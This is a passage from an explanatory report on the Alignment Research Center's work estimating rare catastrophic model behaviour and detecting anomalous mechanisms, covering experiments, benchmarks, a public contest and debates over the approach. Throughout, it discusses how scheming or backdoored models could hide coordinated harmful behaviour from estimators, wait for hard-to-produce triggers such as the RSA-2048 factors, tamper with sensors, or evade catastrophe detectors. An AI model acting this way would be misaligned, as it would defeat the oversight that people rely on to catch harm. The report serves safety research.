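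The Alignment Research Center gives a numerical example. Suppose C flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 different respects at once, and the model has one internal feature responsible for each. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, and the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A few thousand runs would be enough to measure how often each feature is active, and multiplying those frequencies gives the estimate if the features are presumed independent.

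That presumption can make the estimate dangerously low. If the model sometimes decides to cause harm, the decision might activate all 20 features together. If that happens once in a million inputs, the true probability is at least one in a million, and the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ is too low by 34 orders of magnitude. The same error can occur whenever a model detects several signs of one underlying fact, such as the year, because the signs tend to appear together. A useful explanation would have to include the common cause. Otherwise it would be most misleading about deliberate, coordinated behaviour, which is what ARC most wants to detect.

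Covariance propagation could automate such estimates, but ARC considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the model computed each quantity. For example, a first layer might calculate a complicated yes-or-no function of the input whose result looks like a coin toss. If a second layer calculates the same function and outputs 1 whenever the two results match, it always outputs 1. A method that can't analyze the function would treat the results as independent coin tosses and estimate that they match half the time. To improve the estimate, the method would have to detect that both layers perform the same calculation.

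### Training the estimate down

Developers could also use an estimate to make a model safer. In ordinary adversarial training, a red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model on those inputs. This stops working when failures are too rare to find. With a good estimator, the red team would only need to supply a range of inputs that might contain a failure, and gradient descent could adjust the weights to lower the estimated failure rate across that range.

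ARC sees a use for such estimates in the vault example. Developers have no examples of sophisticated sensor tampering to train on, but even skilled tampering might be detected one time in a trillion. If training could lower the estimated probability of *detectable* tampering, it might produce a system that defends the sensors properly.

This puts heavy demands on the estimate, because training rewards any change that lowers it. Such a change could remove the harmful branch or rearrange it so that the estimator no longer detects it. In the example with 20 features, a model that hid their common cause would score as well as one that had become harmless. In the online discussion *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, one participant added that the catastrophe detector would have to withstand the same pressure. Matolcsi also worries about models learning to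 fool the estimate, but thinks much simpler versions of this training could be worth testing now.

### The 2024 experiment

Wu and Hilton (2024) reported ARC's first experiment on the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they chose a harmless, easily defined event: the model ranks one particular token (a word or piece of a word), such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Spanish tokens and fragments of Python code.

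To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost never encounter the target.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare event more common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose only one input produces the target, and it normally appears once in 10 million draws. If the altered distribution produces it once in 100 draws, each appearance counts as 1/100,000 of a hit. Ten thousand draws would give about 100 appearances, worth 0.001 hits, and dividing by 10,000 recovers the true rate of one in 10 million. The simpler method, ITGIS, adjusted the probability of each input token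 separately. The other, MHIS, changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs closer to producing the target, so it could account for combinations of tokens.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations (its internal numbers) on ordinary inputs and estimates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the target. The simpler method, GLD, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. QLD applied the presumption of independence by splitting each of about 65,000 sets of final-layer activations into two uncorrelated parts and combining every first part with every second part. Its estimate was the share of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial sets that would produce the target. A sorting trick removed the need to check each set individually.

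Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a formula that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores about 6.7. The average scores were as follows, with lower being better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
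| GLD (extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best overall. QLD was clearly better than guessing but came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input type, the one-layer model on Spanish tokens. It also got worse as the models got deeper, while MHIS did best on the deepest. More samples improved QLD, but it levelled off while still behind importance sampling, which indicates that the two parts were not really independent.

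Wu and Hilton remained more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event. Training against its estimates therefore amounts to ordinary adversarial training and fails when the trigger is too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate that about one input in 2²⁵⁶ does.

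The experiment was far from the problem that motivated it. A developer who feared one particular token could just block it, and real harm would involve long outputs or actions in the world. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, points out that a formal test can still cover more than it seems to. For example, "the model writes buggy code" becomes a precise event if it means that GPT-4 finds a bug when asked to look for one. Hilton acknowledged in 2025 that QLD uses little of the model's internals, only the last hidden layer, and that ARC hoped for methods that would use earlier layers.

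### What has replaced it

Parulekar and Liu (2026) revised the 2024 ranking in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which repeated the test on the same three models and eight kinds of input. They objected to a correction that Wu and Hilton had applied before scoring. Many of the original estimates were exactly 0, which would have received an infinitely bad score, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer with a real model would not know those probabilities.

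Parulekar and Liu devised a score that can handle zeros and a method, GA-AMLS, that splits one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if each of nine stages keeps the 10% of activations closest to producing the target, the final group represents one case in a billion. After each stage, the method makes small random changes to the remaining activations to find new ones that are at least as close.

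The best method depended on how the score weighted overestimates and underestimates. When it treated them about equally, GA-AMLS beat every older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The importance sampling estimates were often zero. A zero that only reflects a failed search is the worst kind of error for someone checking a dangerous model, so this weakens the 2024 verdict in favour of importance sampling. It gives little support to heuristic explanations, because GA-AMLS fits a distribution to sampled activations and does not explain from the weights why they occur.

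Other researchers have also used sampling, but on full-length outputs and larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. The method alters the model's activations to create a similar but less safe version, samples from that version, and corrects for the difference. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95 per cent of the time. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a staged search to estimate how often prompts cause a model to consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and tests it on ten open-weight and two frontier models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

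These methods are more useful to a developer today than anything ARC has produced for this task. But they still depend on finding the failure, or something close to it, by sampling, so they could miss a model that fails only when it receives a signal nobody can produce. ARC went back to networks with random weights, where its mechanistic estimates can beat sampling, and has not yet done the same for trained language models.

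### Who recognises a catastrophe

Wu and Hilton could define their catastrophe exactly, but an engineering assistant needs a detector, C, that somebody has to build. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires C to have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and it must be possible to train a useful model that almost never triggers C. ARC doesn't know how to build such a detector. Its default idea is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action that the stronger model suggests. The weaker model could take longer, question the stronger one about every part of the plan, run experiments, and object to anything it didn't understand. Doing this for every action in deployment would take too many resources, so developers would rely on an estimate of how often C would object.

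C doesn't have to be very reliable. If it detected only one catastrophe in a hundred, the estimate would be about a hundred times too low, but a deceptive model would still stand out from an honest one. C fails if it could never recognise certain catastrophes and the stronger model can identify which ones, because a deceptive model could then cause only those. False alarms can also hide a deceptive model. If an honest model sets off C by accident once in a billion cases, a deceptive model that C detects once in a trillion won't stand out.

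ARC plans to strengthen C by using mechanistic anomaly detection to tell whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because the model chose it to look that way. Low probability estimation was supposed to avoid the need for this distinction. It is still a cleaner research problem, since people can work on the estimator while assuming they have a detector. But as a complete safety method, it depends on solving the harder problem ARC had set aside.

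### Which inputs the estimate is about

A failure rate also depends on what people will ask the model to do. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears twice. If the three properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The model's weights may contain no information about how often the properties occur together in the prompts people write.

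ARC responds that an estimator needs no more information than the model has. If the weights encode a connection between unkindness and untruth, a good explanation should find it, and if they don't, the model can't deliberately exploit the connection. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for scheming but thinks it excludes more ordinary uses, such as predicting how often a chatbot will respond angrily, since the chatbot's weights probably don't encode that information.

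Even after a year at ARC, he also couldn't explain what it means to know as much as the model, or as the training process, about a rare output. If it means extracting a probability that a scheming model is consciously using in its plans, the task is again eliciting latent knowledge, and he doesn't see how propagating probabilities through the network would help.

Developers could avoid predicting real inputs by training the model to lower the estimated chance of failure on artificial ones, provided those included the situations that matter. Matolcsi doubts that a red team could describe a complex range of realistic inputs and know that it contained a failure. A scheming model might also wait for a signal that is almost impossible to include in the artificial inputs. In an example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody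 has factorised. Somebody will eventually succeed, and the model can easily check the factors by multiplying them. In any range of inputs that developers could construct today, the correct factors would be so improbable that they would have practically no effect on training.

As a partial solution, Hilton suggested describing inputs by a property without being able to produce any. An estimator might accept "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", and perhaps also "pairs of numbers whose product is RSA-2048". But the developers would first have to guess which signal to describe. ARC acknowledges that a deceptive model might know of a future opportunity that the red team does not, and says the estimate would then have to incorporate the model's knowledge of it.

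Matolcsi's main doubt is whether such estimates are possible at all. He asks how often ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words as a prompt, would write at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". There are so many unlikely routes to that ending that he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities, and web searches would make it harder still. ARC agrees that accurate estimates are out of reach in general, because the problem is provably at least as hard as others with no known fast method. It hopes to do well enough to catch deliberate harm, which needs some mechanism built by training that an explanation developed during training might capture. A scheming model would then be easier to detect than a freak sentence like Matolcsi's, though no experiment has yet tested this on a trained model.

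### What an investigation would find

Christiano's proposal to estimate whether an investigation would find something horribly wrong needs no separate definition of a catastrophe. He made the proposal in the August 2026 discussion below *Returning to ARC*, where a reader asked what use a mechanistic explanation of a chess program would be if no person could read it. Christiano answered that it should predict how often the program would win from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games. The explanation would contain no statement that the program had stopped trying, but the estimate would be lower in games where it had, because trying affects the chance of winning.

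This is a more promising use of chess than Matolcsi's because it doesn't require matching the network with an exhaustive search. The rules determine who wins, and the estimator only has to predict the result. The estimator would still need an explanation of the network, which Christiano expects to be as hard to find as an explanation of a language model.

He would treat a takeover in the same way, with investigators serving as the catastrophe detector. They could never look into every incident, but an estimator could predict what they would find in each. The developers would not need a trusted set or a theory of what makes a motive unusual.

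Predicting an investigation is much harder than predicting a chess game, though. The result depends on computers, institutions and people as well as on the model, so the estimator would also need a good description of the world. Christiano accepts that machine learning would have to supply that description, and wants to keep it separate from the mechanistic analysis of the model. Developers would still need some reason to trust the learned description.

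To catch a takeover that an ordinary investigation would miss, Christiano suggested asking what investigators would find if people shut down every AI system and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks reliable answers would provide most of what ARC wants, and that getting them would require solving the core difficulties of alignment.

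## Whether explanations can be found for trained networks

Every use of an explanation considered so far, from flagging a theft to predicting what investigators would find, requires finding the explanation first. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies this step in trained networks small enough to print on a page and in larger networks with random weights. It can now explain the random networks quite well, at least when they are wide and shallow, but it still cannot explain most of the trained ones.

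### Random sampling as the standard to beat

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with notes on how well researchers understand them, equates an explanation of a model with a mechanistic estimate of its performance. Bad explanations are easy to produce. For example, if a model chooses one of ten positions, anyone can estimate without looking at its weights that it will be right 10 per cent of the time. One way to grade such estimates is surprise accounting, which counts the coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. In practice, though, ARC compares an estimate's error and the computation it took with those of random sampling.

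When sampling averages the results of N runs, its mean squared error (the average squared difference from the truth) is the variance of a single result divided by N, so ten times as much computation makes this error ten times smaller. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic procedure, given suitable advice about the network, does at least as well as sampling for any computational budget. The advice contains the explanation. The average-case version of the principle concerns networks with random weights, which have no special structure for the advice to describe.

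Wu and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the network's training history. Their intuition is that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing carefully what to check. They call the conjecture bold, and the evidence for it so far comes from special cases.

### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and carry the values of a few hidden neurons forward to the next step.

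One of them has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x and then y, so its task is to pick the smaller. It has ten parameters: two for reading a number, four for carrying values forward and four for producing a score for each position. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that is always right. Its two neurons hold x and −x after the first number, then y − x and x − y after the second, with any negative value replaced by 0. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the neurons first hold 5 and 0, then 0 and 2. The first position's score is the first neuron's value minus the second's, which is −2, and the second position's score is the reverse, 2. The network therefore picks the second position, which holds the 3.

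The trained model does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. The score for the second position minus the score for the first has the form ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. The model is right if this difference is positive when x > y and negative when y > x. This follows automatically if x and y have opposite signs. Otherwise there are six regions to check. Four lie entirely on one side of the line x = y, and in each of these it is enough for a to be larger than b or the reverse, depending on the region. The line passes through the other two, so a and b have to be almost equal there. In the trained model they agree to within about one part in 2,048.

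This small mismatch determines the error rate. If a and b differ by one part in 2,048, the model switches its answer along a line tilted away from x = y by about 1/4,096 of a radian. It is wrong for inputs between the two lines, which form one wedge where both numbers are positive and another where both are negative. Together, the wedges cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle. The inputs come from bell curves and are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the model should fail in about one in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000, cases. The measured rate is very close to this. Estimating it this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs, while this calculation takes a handful of operations.

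The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of the four carrying weights is larger or smaller than 1, accounts for 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions adds 4. The near-equality in each of the two central regions adds 11 bits, since 2,048 is 2¹¹. Almost no other surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, so it counts this model as fully understood.

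### Where analysis by hand stops

Checking every region works only because there are so few. Each further step applies ReLU again, which can divide the existing regions, so their number can grow exponentially with depth. The bits of surprise would soon outnumber the bits needed to write down all the weights. Training can't have selected more bits than the weights hold, so the explanation would fail ARC's standard for full understanding. It would also take far more computation than sampling.

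The next model ARC analysed has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. With 32 parameters, it is the largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands. The researchers found approximate symmetries in the weights, which let them replace several checks with one, and their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. They were less sure that this amounted to full understanding.

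Researchers have not yet found an explanation for a model with 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. They did find recognisable parts. One neuron approximately holds the largest number seen before the latest one, or 0 if none is positive, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons use these values to help work out the largest number when one position is ignored. If ignoring a position lowers the maximum, that position held the largest number and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time.

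The researchers found meaningful features and used them to build a better network, which would count as a success in much of interpretability. But they accounted for only five of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are harder to interpret. They also didn't track the errors in their approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complicated. They therefore could not calculate from the weights why the accuracy is 95.3 per cent rather than, say, 90.

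Sampling sets a demanding standard even here. One run of this network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about 3 million, and they typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to give an equally precise estimate with the same amount of computation. It would also have to do so on average across many versions of the network with noise added to their weights, since otherwise a method that always answered "95.3 per cent" would pass. ARC has offered this as an open challenge and says a solution would be a major research breakthrough.

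In the August 2026 discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC could not yet give the exhaustive explanations it wants "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He presumably meant with a general method, since people had explained the ten-parameter model by hand. A reader replied that he had already solved the 432-parameter model, and posted an AI-written summary of work in a private repository. According to the summary, his calculated accuracy agrees with the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. Agreement that close is odd, because a sampled figure has random error, and it may mean that the method sorted the errors found by sampling instead of predicting them. The claim needs independent checks before it can be relied on.

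### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had much better results with untrained networks. In a May 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They chose the weights at random and then held them fixed, so the task was to analyse one particular network.

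Their method is a refined form of cumulant propagation, which carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The first refinement is a separate calculation for the cases where a neuron is paired with itself. In a network n neurons wide, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the later terms in the series used to handle ReLU soon become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so cutting the series short there leaves an error that extra width doesn't remove. When Wu and colleagues switched off this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width, as their theory predicted.

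The second refinement makes the method roughly n times faster without changing its answer. A full table of third-order cumulants has about n³ entries, but it can be rebuilt from a compressed form with about n², so the method uses the compressed form throughout.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, this version reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because it needs 1/ε² runs, each with about n² multiplications per layer. The mechanistic method is therefore faster by a factor of about n, but only when the required error is small enough, and ignoring constants that could be large in practice. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which don't include ReLU, but Wu and colleagues believe it can be extended to ReLU.

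They tested ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the methods did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to fourth order. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard technique that spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

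The method loses accuracy with depth, which fits a bound that Wu and colleagues conjecture but have not proved. For a network with L hidden layers of width n, they expect the squared error to be at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ when the method tracks cumulants up to order K, so the bound grows with depth and shrinks with width. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or as the required error shrinks while the width stays the same.

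The method did particularly well on rare events. In one test, the researchers changed a network with four hidden layers so that its output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs, the mechanistic method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. It outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were almost a hundred times smaller than that. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,700.

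This is the best evidence so far that a calculation from the weights can find the frequency of an event too rare to sample. But in a random network, the event happens when many small, nearly unrelated effects add up, which is the situation that the presumption of independence describes best. If training had built a failure into a network, such as a branch that activates only on a particular signal, the failure would have a common cause that this method cannot detect.

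### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

To improve its methods for deep networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up a public contest with AIcrowd, which runs machine learning competitions. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. That share counts as at least one half, so that guesses that use little compute can't win. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but ARC said in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

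The networks have changed from round to round:

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the computing budget in line with the extra depth, and Phase 2 raised it again. In each round, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

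Contrary to ARC's expectation, the best methods in the first full round "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. This should help because, under the conjectured error formula, difficulty rises with the ratio of layers to width. By that measure, Phase 1 was four times as hard as the warm-up, while the Phase 2 networks are comparable to the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues easily beat sampling. The organisers still expected 16 layers to be a challenge.

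AIcrowd set 17 October 2026 as the deadline for Phase 2 and has promised a report with the final rankings and a classification of the methods. The rankings will come from rerunning each team's chosen program on new networks. Until that report appears, details of what worked come mainly from contestants, and nobody has independently confirmed their figures.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a contestant compiled with help from a language model, is the most useful guide to these. Several strong entries tested the network on inputs whose directions were spaced as evenly as possible, paired each input with its negative, and saved computation by skipping neurons that almost never fired. One team reported that random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of an evenly spaced set.

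The same team built a mechanistic estimator that summarised the fourth-order cumulants with a few numbers. The team reported that it had roughly half the error of ARC's fourth-order method and used about 1/200 of the compute. On the 32-layer networks, however, its error was still about eight times that of evenly spaced sampling. The team's better-scoring entry used a mechanistic estimate of an early layer to correct a sampled answer, which lowered the error by 17.6 per cent.

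If these reports hold up, mechanistic calculation is already a useful addition to sampling in deep networks but is some way from replacing it. The Phase 1 result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough mechanistic method exists. But many motivated people, with AI assistance, did not find one for these networks in about six weeks. ARC also offers separate prizes for ideas. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling or on finely tuned constants, so a mechanistic method could win one of these prizes without having the best score.

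### What training changes

ARC is betting that methods for random networks can be adapted to each successive step of training. In the first attempt to train with these estimates, Wu and colleagues used their method to train a random network of width 8 to imitate another of width 16. They followed the slope of the mechanistic estimate instead of the slope of the average over a batch of samples. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the weights of the network being trained stopped being random after the first few steps.

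Training coordinates the weights, so a method can't safely treat the five neurons that compute maximums in the 432-parameter model as unrelated. The model is also narrow, with only 16 neurons, and applies the same weights ten times in succession. Cumulant propagation would have trouble with a network that narrow even if its weights were random.

Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as the sum of a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part. The methods for random networks would handle the random part, and the structured part would go into the advice. The Alignment Research Center plans to apply this idea as follows:

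1. Watch training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice that improves a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

ARC wants to watch training because the structure may be impossible to recover from the finished weights.

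The second step is the least developed. ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training determine every weight in its network, so a short program could reproduce it. But running that program would mean repeating all of the training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. ARC doesn't yet know how an estimator would use such a series. It says a good example in some simple kind of computation would be a huge win, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

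Christiano has suggested that a network with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation of roughly the same size, built up during training, that can answer most questions about the network. A very specific question might need some extra advice. The explanation would leave out the endless unstructured details of the network's behaviour, and the estimator would capture more of them the longer it ran.

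### Facts that are not in the weights

So far the inputs have been random numbers with a known distribution, but a real model's inputs come from the world. ARC accepts that it has to learn about them from samples, and hopes to gain an advantage by using the samples only to describe the inputs. For example, suppose each input is a single number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, and the model fails if the number is above 3. One way to estimate the failure rate is to count the failures in a set of samples. Another is to estimate the average from the samples, then calculate how much of the bell curve lies above 3. If the true average is 0 and there are many samples, the second method's squared error is about 70 times smaller, because every sample helps to estimate the average, while only about one in 740 is a failure.

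The advantage depends on the inputs following a bell curve. If large numbers are more common than in a bell curve, the second method will underestimate the failure rate however many samples it receives. For realistic data, the description of the inputs would have to be much more detailed. ARC mentions that it could be a generative model, such as one that produces images.

Matolcsi fears that ARC's project will fail here. GPT-2, an early language model, predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The full reason involves American politics and is not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about its training data, which ARC calls an empirical regularity. But if an explanation can take any regularity as given, it can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. Such an explanation would not show why the model behaves well, and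 it would fit a deceptively aligned model perfectly.

Demanding deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. A model's weights may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity accounts for both. A search for explanations that was rewarded for connecting the two facts might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception. Tools such as web searches and code interpreters add further facts that are not in the model's weights.

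Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had become clearer since Matolcsi left. ARC had once expected to accept some purely logical facts without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. Christiano agreed that this was worrying, because it was hard to say why the model's honesty shouldn't be accepted the same way. ARC now intends to explain everything about a self-contained computation, which in chess would include how much losing a queen lowers a player's chance of winning.

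Explanations would then need brute facts only for data from outside, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely means specifying the model. A search that favours simple facts should therefore have to derive the good behaviour from something else rather than assume it. Facts about tools, such as that a calculator gives correct answers, would be learned from data, much as the model learned them.

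This explains where to draw the line better than ARC's earlier position did, but it relies heavily on simplicity. Matolcsi had pointed out in an earlier exchange that ordinary training also favours simple solutions and can still produce a schemer. An explanation has to reveal the scheming reliably, even when doing so doesn't help it account for the model's performance in training. Someone else at ARC had conceded to him that no realistic safety application could avoid empirical regularities, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. Christiano thinks a test would be fairly quick once ARC can explain networks in self-contained settings, which it can't yet do. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the new answers.

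### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. This is the idea behind the no-coincidence principle. Researchers have not yet been able to explain neural networks. They can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but they can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano believes that networks differ from other computations only in being far more complicated.

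The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated ones, and Christiano hopes that, with the right setup, it could find the explanations too. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

AlgZoo is evidence against the second bet, but not strong evidence. A network with 432 parameters takes very little computing to train, yet skilled researchers have put a great deal of effort into explaining one and have not so far succeeded. However, they worked mostly by hand on a finished network, whereas ARC intends to use an automated search that follows training from the beginning. Nobody has built such a search, so there is no comparable evidence about it. The record of mathematics may also be too encouraging, since mathematicians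 can choose which patterns to work on and have sometimes taken centuries to explain them.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, applying the methods to models trained on real data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. Matolcsi recalls that his colleagues usually put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent, much higher than his own estimate.

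Christiano thinks a 10 per cent chance is enough to justify the work. He puts the chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent, and regards ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. Allowing for the ways it could fail, he expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

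He also sees a significant chance that, if the approach fails, this will be clear within 6 to 12 months, or by about August 2027. ARC is prepared to abandon a method for finding explanations if the compute it requires grows faster than the compute required to train the networks themselves.

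## What existing detectors have achieved

While the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to explain trained networks, other researchers have built anomaly detectors that don't use explanations. Most of them compare a model's activations on a new input with its activations on trusted examples, and treat a large difference as a sign of unusual processing. These detectors already run on language models with billions of weights. But a model can have unusual activations without producing its output for an unusual reason, and only experiments can show how often the two occur together.

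### The case for starting with experiments

Erik Jenner, who works on such detectors with collaborators, describes the task as sorting untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous, given a network and a trusted set. The detector's builders may look at the untrusted inputs but don't know which are anomalous. If they did, they could train an ordinary classifier.

Jenner accepts that there is no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding a definition may be the biggest part of the problem. He suggests collecting cases that most people would intuitively call anomalous, building detectors that catch them, and then making the cases harder. Related fields such as backdoor detection already have methods and test cases to borrow. It is also easier to agree on a detector's score than on whether an interpretability researcher has understood a network. If ARC's theory produces a practical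 algorithm, researchers could use the same tests to compare it with cruder methods.

Jenner's serious concern about this approach is that researchers can only test detectors on cases where they already know the answers. These cases may all differ from the ones that matter, and the difference might be hard to notice. Researchers could also tune their detectors to the peculiarities of the tests. Jenner hopes to limit both problems by using many different tests and making some of them harder than real use.

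### A vault made of code

One early set of tests was based directly on ARC's vault. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four collections of texts in which measurements sometimes look good when the real outcome is bad. In one collection, each text is a short Python program in which the vault is a list containing an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and then three measurements report the greatest shine and hardness in the vault and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, leaving behind a rock that is just as hard, but the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that the other two measurements still indicate a diamond.

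The trusted set has 5,000 programs built from 29 simple templates that never lead to tampering. The untrusted set has 20,000 programs, which also draw on 76 harder templates, and in a tenth of them all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. The task is to turn a model that can predict the measurements into one that recognises whether the diamond is really there, without seeing the true answer for any untrusted program. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four collections but left room for improvement.

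People wrote the tampering by hand, and the model only had to predict what the tampered measurements would show. The setup therefore resembles ARC's predictor reasonably well, but it is a poor imitation of a system that tampers for its own purposes.

A model with a backdoor has been trained on examples in which a trigger, such as a particular word, always goes with a bad response. It behaves normally until the trigger appears and then misbehaves, much as a deceptively aligned model might behave well until it saw an opportunity. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can count a detector's mistakes. They also use backdoors because nobody can readily obtain a model that has learned to deceive by itself, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026).

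### Measuring distance from normal

The standard simple detector works as follows:

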